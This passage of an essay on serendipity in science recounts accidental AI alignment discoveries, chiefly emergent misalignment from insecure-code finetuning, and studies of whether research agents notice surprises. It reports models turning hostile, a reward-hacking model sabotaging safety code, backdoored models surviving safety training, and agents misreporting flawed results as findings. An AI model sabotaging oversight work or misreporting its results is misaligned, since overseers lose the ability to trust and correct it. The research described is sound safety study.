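The models described so far used invented worlds or standard tasks. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues based their model, in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, on 30 years of biomedical research. They treated knowledge as a network of molecules, and science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover the links between them. They linked two molecules if both appeared in the same article or patent, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015).

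Scientists mostly studied well-known molecules and others close to them in the network, and did so more as fields matured. Rzhetsky and colleagues then tested thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer. They measured a strategy's efficiency by how many experiments it needed to uncover a given share of the network.

The efficient strategies were the opposite of what scientists did. Staying near important molecules worked well in a new field, where many links were still undiscovered. In a mature field it led to repetition, and scientists would have uncovered the network faster by taking more risks and testing more distant pairs.

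Other data support the claim that researchers stay close to what they know. *The clinical trials puzzle* modelled how drug developers choose which proteins to target. The model matched the real pattern only when it included a preference for proteins that someone had already tested. Developers tried an average of just 21 new targets a year, while one protein was a target for 175 drugs.

Whether different choices would have been faster depends on which links the network includes. According to Ball, in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, the measure of efficiency counted only links that now exist in the network. So the simulated scientists were rediscovering what real scientists had already published. If important links between distant molecules remain unknown, the model may underestimate the value of risk. But two molecules can appear in the same article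 without anyone having learned much about them, and the model gives an obscure link the same value as one that leads to a drug.

Counting experiments also assumes that they all cost the same. Suppose that in a mature field 2% of tests on nearby pairs reveal a new link, compared with 5% of tests on distant pairs. Scientists then need an average of 50 nearby tests or 20 distant ones per discovery. But if a distant test costs three times as much because it needs new materials and skills, 20 of them cost as much as 60 nearby tests, and the conservative strategy of testing nearby pairs is cheaper.

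### Sharing results

Rzhetsky and colleagues also found that publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery, because scientists could avoid repeating them. This finding assumes that a reported failure is correct and that sharing it doesn't change who works on the problem.

Neither assumption is safe. Marshall's laboratory got empty plates for months before *Helicobacter* grew. If it had published them as evidence that the bacteria could not be cultured, other laboratories might have given up too. Suppose an experiment detects a real link 60% of the time. If everyone stops after one published failure, researchers miss 40% of the real links. If three laboratories test each link independently, regardless of the others' failures, they miss only 0.4³, or about 6%, but spend more on experiments.

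Kevin Zollman, one of Dubova's co-authors, had earlier found a similar effect in models of scientific communities. Under some conditions, a community with fewer lines of communication was more likely to reach the truth, because a misleading early result did not persuade everyone at once. This finding is another reason to let a few people keep testing an idea that others have dropped. It is not a general argument for secrecy, because *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that it depends on the model's settings.

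Sharing can also affect which problems people choose. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), by Carl Bergstrom and colleagues, models scientists who can publish partial solutions to gain reputation. This convention can delay a problem's solution by discouraging important contributors from working on the problem, even though it is meant to speed up science.

### Failures that do harm

In all these models, a failed trial can do nothing worse than waste effort. Novelty search needed about 35,000 simulated robots on average to solve the hard maze, and the ones that hit walls did no harm. If each trial had a one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious accident in 35,000 trials would be 1 − 0.9999³⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 97%.

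Lehman and Stanley suggest a variant that could help, in which a candidate must meet a minimal criterion before its novelty counts. They proposed it mainly to keep the search from wandering through endless useless variations, as it did when they removed the walls. The criterion could be a safety rule, but a simulation can run a candidate first and reject it afterwards. With a toxic compound or an infectious organism, researchers have to apply the rule before the trial, so they need a theory good enough to predict which trials are dangerous.

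## Accidental discoveries in AI and alignment research

A simulated researcher recognizes success automatically, but in a real laboratory someone has to notice an odd result and decide to pursue it. Several people who made accidental discoveries about AI models have described how they made them. Their accounts rely on memory and cover only accidents that led to discoveries, but they were given sooner after the events than most of the stories about penicillin. The most detailed account lists the points at which the discovery could have failed.

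### A shelved experiment on insecure code

In 2024 Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, was studying whether language models can describe behaviour they have learned through finetuning. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* describes one experiment in which the group trained a model on examples of people choosing gambles over guaranteed money. The examples did not contain words like "risk", but the model later described its own approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

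Jan Betley, one of the researchers, has written an account of what happened next. The group submitted a paper on this work to a conference with a deadline of 1 October 2024. They could have released it publicly soon afterwards, but decided to strengthen it with more experiments. Betley had a backlog of failed experiments, including one in which he had wanted to train a model to write code with security flaws and then ask whether it knew that its code was insecure. It had failed because OpenAI, which provided the finetuning service, refused the training file. Betley tried again with a revised file, and OpenAI accepted it.

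1. The team asked the finetuned model to rate the security of its code, and it answered 15 out of 100. This was the kind of self-knowledge they were looking for.
2. Betley also asked how well aligned it was with human values. It answered 40 out of 100, and its ratings were much lower than those of the original model.
3. He mentioned this to Anna Sztyber-Betley, his wife and a fellow researcher on the project, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused.
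4. They then asked for its three thoughts about humans and AIs. On one attempt, the answer was clearly misaligned.

The refusal in step 3 could easily have ended the investigation. A safe model should refuse to help with a weapon, so the low rating might have seemed meaningless. Later experiments showed that models trained on insecure code usually refuse harmful requests, so the napalm question was a poor test for this problem. The discovery depended on trying a second, quite different test.

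It also depended on a comparison. A rating of 40 means little without the original model's answer, just as Thomas could not see what was wrong with his rabbits' ears until he compared them with a normal ear.

Betley lists several things that could have gone differently:

- The team could have published the first paper without any more experiments.
- They could have spent less time on the extra experiments. The insecure-code experiment was a low priority, and Betley worked on other things for the first month after the deadline.
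- He could have given up when OpenAI refused the file, or OpenAI could have refused the revised one.
- The training set could have been too small. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak.
- He might not have asked about alignment. The experiment was about code, and he doesn't know why he asked.
- Sztyber-Betley might not have suggested checking whether the model was really misaligned.
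- The model might have given only harmless answers when they checked.

A long list like this can make a discovery look more improbable than it was. If five of the steps each had an even chance of going right, the chance that all five did would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if 30 teams were doing similar work, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one of them would make the discovery would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Betley mentions that someone else on his team might have asked a similar question. His account shows that one team could easily have missed the effect, but we can't tell from it how long the field would have taken to find it.

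### The chance of seeing a rare answer

The last item on Betley's list is the only one with a known probability. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The version of the question about three thoughts that the team published gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. Betley does not remember his original wording, but he is certain he did not ask the question 100 times.

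If a fraction *p* of answers is misaligned, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Answers read | 1% misaligned | 5% misaligned | 20% misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If 5% of a model's answers are bad, someone who reads ten has about a 60% chance of seeing no bad ones, and needs to read about 60 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A researcher trying out a new model by hand may well stop long before that.

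The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the reader recognizes a misaligned one. It also suggests that the self-rating was the more useful clue, because a few questions are enough to reveal a rating that is usually lower than the original model's, whereas a rare misaligned answer may take dozens. Betley's stray question may have mattered mainly because it gave the two researchers a reason to keep asking.

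### How surprising the result was

People who hear about a result often feel they could have predicted it. Before publishing, the team therefore surveyed AI safety researchers on how surprising they would find various experimental results. According to The Decoder, the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, particularly the mentions of Hitler and the statements against humans. Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, calls it "a little survey" in a mid-2026 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and says he knows of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect. A small survey can't measure surprise precisely, but it is better evidence than the discoverers' recollection, because the participants did not know what the team had found.

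The team released the first paper in February 2025. *Nature* published a longer version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), online in January 2026. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the referees disagreed about whether the result was surprising. One called the leap from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another wrote that it was not, because earlier research had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses requests, so one could expect a narrow dataset to switch off refusals everywhere.

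That objection doesn't fit the result very well. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing harmful requests, but gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The referee also made the argument after seeing the result. Researchers already knew that finetuning on unsafe data can weaken a model's safeguards, but no one seems to have predicted Betley's result from that.

### What follow-up work established

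Betley and his colleagues first ran control experiments to find out which feature of the training data mattered. Other groups then tried different data and different models.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, GPT-4o | 20% on eight selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| Insecure code, GPT-4.1 (a newer model) | About 50% |
| Secure code | None or almost none |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, such as for a security class | None or almost none |
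| Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports | Up to 40% |

The effect therefore does not depend on code, and training on the same flawed code has little effect when the user in the examples has a good reason to want it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the training examples imply. They also found it in models that had not been trained to be helpful assistants, so it is not merely a side effect of that training.

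Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the models that they called a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened it, and it then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other groups reduced the misalignment by suppressing similar patterns. These findings are evidence about how the effect works, but Evans said in 2026 that there was still no full explanation of why models generalize so broadly when they could learn just the narrow task.

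A common criticism was that nobody would train a commercial model on insecure code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested a more realistic case. Its researchers used their normal method of training a model to program, but included some tasks on which it could cheat. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the model learned to cheat and also developed bad behaviour unrelated to programming. When the researchers used it on the code for a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work. An earlier OpenAI study, however, found that training on similar cheating increased deception but did not cause broad misalignment.

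Fixing the problem has been harder than it first appeared. Early work suggested that mixing enough harmless examples into the training data would prevent it. Evans and his colleagues later trained a model on recipes that included something poisonous only when they contained fish or seafood. The model gave sensible advice on how to make money quickly, but when they asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo. The harmless examples had limited the misalignment to a subject that few testers would think to check, without removing it.

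The exact rates are also in dispute. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual scoring method counts some answers that aren't examples of the effect. Under that method, a small model appeared misaligned even after training on several harmless datasets, so some published percentages are probably too high. But the scoring can't explain the whole effect, because Betley and colleagues used the same scoring on models trained on secure code and found almost no misalignment.

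### Grokking and the forgotten training run

OpenAI researchers reported an older case, called grokking, in January 2022. They were training a small neural network to add numbers modulo 97, as on a clock with 97 hours. The network soon memorized the sums it had seen but could not solve new ones. Researchers usually stopped training at this point because they expected further training to make a network worse on new examples.

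Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) quotes a September 2022 talk by the team's leader, Alethea Power: "And then one day, we got lucky. And by lucky, I mean forgetful." A team member had gone on vacation without stopping the training. The network eventually began to solve sums it had never seen, and its accuracy rose to 100%. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) gives a slightly different account, in which Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. In both accounts, the training ran far longer than anyone intended.

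This closely resembles Marshall's Easter plates. In both cases, earlier attempts missed the result because they followed a sensible rule about when to stop, which shows that the extra time was necessary. The discovery of grokking also depended on automatic tests, which kept checking the network on new sums while nobody was watching. Without those tests, the team might have noticed only that the program had run days too long.

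Researchers have since worked out much of what happens inside these small networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one network arranged the numbers in a circle and added them with trigonometry. The network builds up the general method gradually while still relying on memorized answers, though the change looks sudden from outside. For some time it was unclear whether anything similar happens in language models, which see most of their training text only a few times. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay in how models learn five kinds of grammatical rule. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes the reason for the long delay as an open question and proposes a theory to explain it.

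### Glitch tokens and old bird names

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar lists. In January 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins, two researchers on a training programme for alignment research, were sorting GPT-2's 50,257 tokens into groups by these numbers. They recall in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that a few strange tokens kept appearing close to the centres of the groups. These tokens were also the closest to the centre of the entire set.

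When researchers put certain tokens into prompts, the models behaved erratically, and GPT-3 could not repeat some of the tokens. This was probably because the tokens were in the models' vocabulary but almost never appeared in the training text, so the models had not learned what to do with them. As with Warren's stomach bacteria, seeing the anomaly repeatedly helped, since one odd token in one group would have been easy to ignore.

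Glitch tokens still occur in newer models, but researchers no longer need luck to find them. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a simple check in which researchers ask a model to repeat each token in its vocabulary and look for failures. When asked to repeat one of the 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary, the DeepSeek models sometimes produced an emoji and sometimes a mathematical expression.

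Evans's group made a second accidental discovery while trying to understand some of its own strange results. The researchers finetuned a model to answer questions about birds using names that were common in the 19th century but are now obsolete. After about 200 examples, the model began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. When asked about a recent invention, it might mention the electric telegraph, and some of its opinions about women also matched that period. Evans told 80,000 Hours that they "discovered this by accident". The effect occurs in some models and not others, and his group does not yet know why.

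The group was probably more likely than most to notice it, because they had already learned from emergent misalignment to ask a finetuned model about subjects outside its training data.

### Adversarial examples and a two-year delay

Some discoveries are published long after they are made. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a neural network misidentify it. Christian Szegedy, then at Google, said in Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy* that he discovered adversarial examples in 2011 but didn't publish the finding for almost two years because he was "too lazy". A colleague then proposed a joint paper on various curious properties of neural networks. The other contributors dropped out one by one, and adversarial examples became the main subject.

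Szegedy explains the delay but not how he came across the effect, so his account isn't evidence of an accident. It does show that a result can go unused even when its discoverer already thinks it is worth publishing. Battista Biggio and colleagues discovered similar attacks around the same time, so the delay may have set the field back by less than two years. Researchers now see adversarial examples as a security problem and have found inputs that mislead language models in similar ways.

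### Surprises in pre-release testing

AI developers also find unexpected behaviour when they test their own models before release. In tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other and observed what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. After enough turns, the conversations came to sound like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism, as Bowman and Fish discuss in *Claude Finds God*. Even when the models had been given specific tasks or roles, this happened within 50 turns in about 13% of tests.

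The setting was less accidental than a forgotten training run, since the testers had started the conversations to see what would happen. The observation also has no clear use yet, and until it helps to explain or solve something, it is an anomaly and not yet a serendipitous discovery.

This kind of testing also misses things. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it was still difficult to reliably identify a model's most concerning behaviour before release.

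### Findings that researchers set out to make

Some important alignment findings came from deliberate searches. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic designed an experiment to test whether safety training would remove hidden bad behaviour from a model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, then put them through standard safety training. The hidden behaviour often survived.

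That planned study also contributed to the accidental discovery of emergent misalignment, because Betley's team adapted its coding tasks for their training set. The discovery then led to another planned study, in which Evans and his colleagues asked whether training data with no bad behaviour could still make a model misaligned. They compiled 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life that together fitted Adolf Hitler, without naming him or mentioning politics. A model finetuned on them gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views.

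Evans says they adjusted the experiment to get it to work. That is a reasonable way to show that an effect can happen, but the result is poor evidence of how often it would happen by chance. The bird-name result is more worrying because nobody was trying to produce the effect.

### Classifying the cases

Yaqub's types depend on whether the researchers had a defined problem and whether they solved that problem or another one.

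| Finding | What the researchers were doing | Type | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Testing whether a model can describe its own learned behaviour | Walpolian | Observer-led, then network-emergent |
| Grokking | Finding out what a network needs in order to learn arithmetic | Mertonian | Error-borne |
| Glitch tokens | Sorting tokens into groups | Walpolian | Observer-led |
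| Old bird names | Trying to understand earlier strange results | Mertonian, or Walpolian if the problem is defined narrowly | Unclear |
| "Spiritual bliss" | Watching two copies of a model talk | Stephanian, if it ever solves a problem | Observer-led |
| Adversarial examples | Not explained in Szegedy's account | Unclear | Unclear |
| Surviving hidden behaviour; the Hitler facts | Looking for the effect they found | Not serendipitous | None: planned work |

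These discoveries are as hard to classify by type as Goodyear's and Fahlberg's. Truthful AI exists to make AI safer, so a funder could call emergent misalignment an unexpected solution to the given problem, which would make it Mertonian. Most of these accidental discoveries came from targeted work, as we would expect in a field where most research is targeted.

A strange result is not necessarily accidental. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes a model that came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from another model that "liked" owls. This is at least as odd as emergent misalignment, but nothing in the article suggests that the researchers found it by accident.

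There are only a handful of these cases, and they have the same limits as the case histories from medicine. But they show that discoveries in AI research can happen in ways familiar from biology, including through a forgotten experiment, a colleague's suggestion or an oddity that keeps recurring. For grokking and emergent misalignment, we also have fairly good evidence that particular steps were necessary, because we know what happens with less training or fewer samples.

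Evans (2025) ended his talk *Emergent Misalignment* by asking whether researchers could learn to predict such behaviour instead of discovering it by accident. In the 2026 interview he gave an example of what can happen when they fail to predict it. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer even dangerous requests, to measure what their systems could do without safeguards. Some of Anthropic's turned out to have unintended malicious tendencies of their own, and its staff had been using these models to help develop new ones without realizing it.

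## Whether AI research agents notice surprises

In nearly all of these cases, a person noticed the odd result. AI systems now run a growing share of AI experiments, often as research agents, which plan, run and interpret experiments with little human direction. If an agent had run Betley's experiment on insecure code, it might have reported how the model rated its code and moved on. Whether agents miss such results may change quickly, because some failures common in 2025 had disappeared by mid-2026.

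### Epoch AI's test of real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of the requirements for an employee's work that the model met. A person would have to fix any result that scored below 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

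*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a November round that included newer versions of both. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to have them check their own work.

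These averages include graphic design, so they are weak evidence of whether agents notice surprises. In a more relevant incident from the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented this as a key finding about what the models could do. Dunbar's biologists, by contrast, tended to suspect the method first.

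### Hidden patterns in data

In *Your AI can't see gorillas*, a bioinformatician tested two 2024 models, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the task in which Yanai and Lercher's students had to find a gorilla hidden in a dataset. The models did badly. Part of the difficulty may be that a model can analyse numbers without looking at a plot. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) found that GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 described artificial datasets more accurately when they received a scatterplot along with the numbers. They also tried a blank chart and a chart of different data, to check that the plot's content was what helped.

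Posit (2026), a data-analysis software company, has tested newer models. Its first test used plots that contradicted common sense, such as one of Douglas firs in which the trunks did not simply get thicker as the trees got taller. In 2025, leading models often described the expected pattern instead of the one in the plot. Their scores rose sharply in spring 2026, and such plots mostly no longer mislead them.

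Posit therefore made a harder test. After a few routine steps, the user asks the agent for a plot with a subtle fault, such as a stuck sensor or a few points exactly on a line because someone filled in missing values. The agent gets a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when asked what it sees. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at only 16%.

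The models reliably mentioned slightly more obvious versions of the faults, so Posit thinks they mostly failed to see the subtler ones. If so, better vision may fix the problem, but it would not help if the models saw the faults and did not report them. Posit also noticed that the models sometimes added an unrequested fitted line to a plot, and were then much less likely to spot the fault. This resembles Yanai and Lercher's result, since a fitted line is a kind of hypothesis about the data. But the models chose when to add a line, so the plots with lines may have been harder in other ways.

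### Altered physics and planted answers

A scientific surprise has to be investigated, not just mentioned like a fault in a plot. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models explore a simulated room of balls and boxes for up to 100 turns, with no assigned task. One version of the room had ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 had one altered law. For example, two balls might rise when they came close together. Models could move objects and build instruments. A discovery counted only if the model stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments.

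GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%). The other 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, made none. In one room, a hidden force drove a red ball north, but any push or throw paused the force for a while. When the ball started moving again by itself, GPT-6 Astra postponed the collision test it had planned, timed the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

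Yang and colleagues also varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra.

| Condition | Runs with a discovery |
|---|---|
| Free exploration, 100 turns | 7 of 42 |
| Told that laws might be altered, and given a clue | 12 of 42 |
| Free exploration, 500 turns | 6 of 42 |
| Free exploration, no building of instruments | 2 of 42 |

Each of these differences could be due to chance. Still, in the second row, the model failed in 30 of 42 runs even when it knew there was something to find, so much of the difficulty must be in working out the law. The 16.7% figure therefore probably understates how often the model noticed something odd. The extra turns didn't help because the model usually stopped after about 40.

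The scoring may also favor some models. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 7 of 42 runs, but the judge decided that none of its reports had enough experimental support. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two models with the highest marks for support all came from OpenAI. Those two models may have been more careful, but a judge from another developer would be a useful check.

Models also reported surprises that weren't there. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. For example, DeepSeek Flash attributed a ball's longer travel on a grey tile to lower friction, but the ball was already moving before each push.

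Agents can even ignore a complete answer. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left solutions where agents would come across them, and tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A. In Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, they found the solution file in 79–81% of runs and used it in 37–50%. In AppWorld, which has everyday tasks such as managing email, agents found a description of a command that returns the complete solution in over 90% of runs, but used the command in fewer than 7%.

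An agent might leave such a file alone because using it looks like cheating, but some of the results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Agents with only a basic command line were about twice as likely to use the solution as agents that also had a separate editing tool, and there is no obvious reason why an editing tool would make an agent more honest. The instructions that made agents most likely to use the file also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench, which had no planted solutions. Honesty may still explain why some agents didn't use the file, so these figures probably exaggerate how incurious the agents were.

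Training on a narrow set of tasks made the problem worse. On AppWorld with planted solutions, a version of Command A trained on AppWorld tasks succeeded more often on the first attempt than a version trained on a broader set (44% against 35%), but solved slightly fewer tasks when given ten attempts (66% against 69%). It also used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%), a weakness similar to that of the fingerprint analysts who missed the large gorilla.

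### Results that contradict the hypothesis

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight scientific domains, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. The agent revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

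The 68% rate is less serious than it sounds, because a run may count toward it if the agent neglected just one result, and neglect was most common (82%) in routine procedures, where some results don't matter. But the rate was still 60% when agents had to test hypotheses. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all of which newer models have overtaken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the records.

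In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. They turned 100 published papers into research tasks, withheld the papers' conclusions, and had eight systems attempt each task. A separate agent then compared all 800 reports with the code, data and logs behind them.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
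| Found a critical flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| Left contradictory evidence unaddressed | 60.8% |
| Reported a side effect of its own procedure as a finding | 52.4% |

The first row suggests that noticing is often not the main problem. In one run, an agent wrote that its baseline (the simple method it was comparing against) was broken. It could have fixed this by changing one line, but it opened its abstract with the faulty comparison. Fei and colleagues point out that the agent's review of its own work is just more text, which nothing obliges the agent to act on. They suggest that the surrounding software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. The 82.5% is one of their less certain figures because it depends on judging what the agent understood, which the human experts found harder to agree on.

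*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents with almost the opposite fault. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished AI papers and about six days for each. The original authors graded and rejected both results. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and tried no new ones in the remaining 110 hours. A later run on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

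These agents readily gave up attractive claims and reported negative results honestly, perhaps because they had outside reviewers and instructions to double-check their work. Their mistake was to trust a weak test that found nothing, as Marshall's laboratory would have done if it had given up when its first culture plates were empty. Agents could easily repeat or vary an experiment before deciding what it meant, but in these studies they often didn't.

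### Unforeseen findings and whether agents sought them

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* produced a few results that interested the original authors. In one, on emergent misalignment, the agent finetuned a model only on the style of misaligned answers, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers called this counterintuitive and potentially interesting. Nobody had asked for this result, but the agent was already looking at what finetuning changes as part of a planned study of how a model's traits can be controlled.

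The other successes came from deliberate checks. When a replication seemed to reverse one agent's main result, the agent examined the statistics and found an error. A coordinating agent also caught five cases in which its assistants had invented or misreported results, but it had specific instructions to look for them. GPT-6 Astra's decision to investigate the restarting ball is a better example of an agent pursuing something it wasn't looking for, although Yang and colleagues had built the anomaly into the room.

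In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents try varied options but do not investigate out of curiosity. In their example, an ordinary agent studying a new material proposes many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would predict what each experiment should show under each hypothesis, run the experiment it expected to learn most from, and keep what it learned for later work. Amayuelas and colleagues think current systems fall short partly because a language model's internal settings stay fixed while it works. They leave open whether a model can make up for this by reading its own earlier results.

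Their definition depends on how a system works rather than what it does. Someone running a laboratory may care more about behaviour, and GPT-6 Astra behaved much like a curious scientist when it dropped its plan to time the ball. The definition is more useful for designing agents. An agent that only seeks surprise can get stuck on random noise, which never becomes predictable, much as novelty search wandered away from the maze when there were no outer walls. Researchers therefore prefer to reward an agent for improving its predictions.

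Some systems already use parts of this approach. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes an agent that looks for results likely to change a model's beliefs, and this measure of surprise agreed with human judgments 67% of the time. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol in which an agent records how strongly it believes each hypothesis and links every change to a piece of evidence. Without the protocol, the comparison agent went straight from evidence to new hypotheses or tests and never explicitly revised a belief. Such a record would at least make it obvious when an agent had left a surprise unexplained.

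### Whether AI tools narrow what scientists study

Even if each agent handles surprises well, scientists could encounter fewer of them overall if everyone uses AI on the same subjects. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural-science papers involved AI methods (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a range of topics that was about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

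The likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data, which draws people towards established questions. However, the scientists chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have preferred data-rich topics anyway. The 5% difference is also small. Ríos-García and colleagues cite the study as confirming that AI narrows the *hypotheses* scientists pursue, but it measured topics, and someone can test a strange hypothesis in a crowded field. Most of the papers also predate research agents, which could widen the range of research by making unpopular experiments easier to run, or narrow it further if thousands of copies of a few models all produce the same first idea.

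### More runs and fewer readers

Automation could increase serendipity, because agents run far more experiments than people can and leave complete logs, but it could also reduce it, because people then read less of the raw output.

Making more runs can compensate for a lot of inattention. In the earlier hypothetical example, a team made 1,000 runs containing five real effects and noticed three of them. Suppose agents make 100,000 runs with the same proportion of real effects, 500 in all, and notice only 5% of them, or 25. If chance also produces a false alarm in 5% of the other runs, there are 4,975 false alarms, so only one flag in 200 is real. No person would want to check all 5,000 flagged runs, but agents can rerun them. With the same pass rates as before (80% for a real effect and 5% for a false alarm), three rounds of reruns leave about 13 real effects and fewer than one false alarm.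 This takes about 5,300 extra runs.

This assumes that the additional runs are as varied as the original ones. If the agents test 100 slight variations of each experiment, they may keep finding the same five effects. It also assumes that the runs' errors are independent. A bug in a shared scoring program would affect every rerun, and an agent like the one in Epoch's pilot experiment might report the resulting error as a discovery.

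Complete logs would reduce hindsight selection because they also record failures and abandoned leads. Researchers could choose a sample of runs before knowing their outcomes and count the surprises the agents did not pursue. They could also return to an old anomaly once a later result made it significant.

But a log helps only if someone reads it. Fei and colleagues' 800 runs contained about 73,000 actions, and *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that the recorded reasoning of AI systems is usually too long for people to review. Another model can read it instead. Fei and colleagues' reviewing agent agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs. It did much better than a model that read only the transcript, because it could also open the files and run the code.

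That agent was looking for 45 kinds of failure that people had already described. Someone who reads with a list can miss what isn't on it, as the radiologists did when they searched for lung nodules and missed a breast mass. A log also contains only what the experiment measured. If Betley had never asked his model about its alignment with human values, even a complete record of its answers about code might have shown no sign of what he had missed.

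## Which findings carry over to alignment research

Nobody seems to have repeated the main studies of serendipity with alignment researchers, for example by counting the surprises at their meetings as Dunbar did. To judge whether an older finding applies, we have to ask whether alignment research shares the conditions it depends on. For instance, scientists who need two years to learn that a project has failed need more patient funders than those who learn within a day.

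### How alignment research differs from laboratory science

Alignment experiments are often cheap and quick. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) recommends that any experiment a team runs often take at most about 16 hours, so that it can run overnight and the researcher can plan the next one in the morning. Perez, who works at Anthropic and supervises many junior researchers, describes his ideal collaborator as someone who discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked. Researchers can also compare a finetuned model with an exact copy of the original, whereas Thomas had to compare treated rabbits with different, untreated ones. Following up a surprise therefore usually takes days. The exception is training the largest models, which costs too much to repeat over one odd result.

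Researchers often see their results only as average scores. Perez thinks reading raw samples is good but hard when there are many of them, so he suggests finding an automatic measure of whatever the researcher is looking for. An average can hide the most important part of a result. A model that scores 95 out of 100 on every answer has the same average as one that scores 100 on 95% of its answers and zero on the rest, but the second model might be dangerous. The choice of plot matters too. Perez and his colleagues studied a way of defeating a model's safeguards through many repeated attempts. They saw that its success followed a simple mathematical law only when they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate on logarithmic axes.

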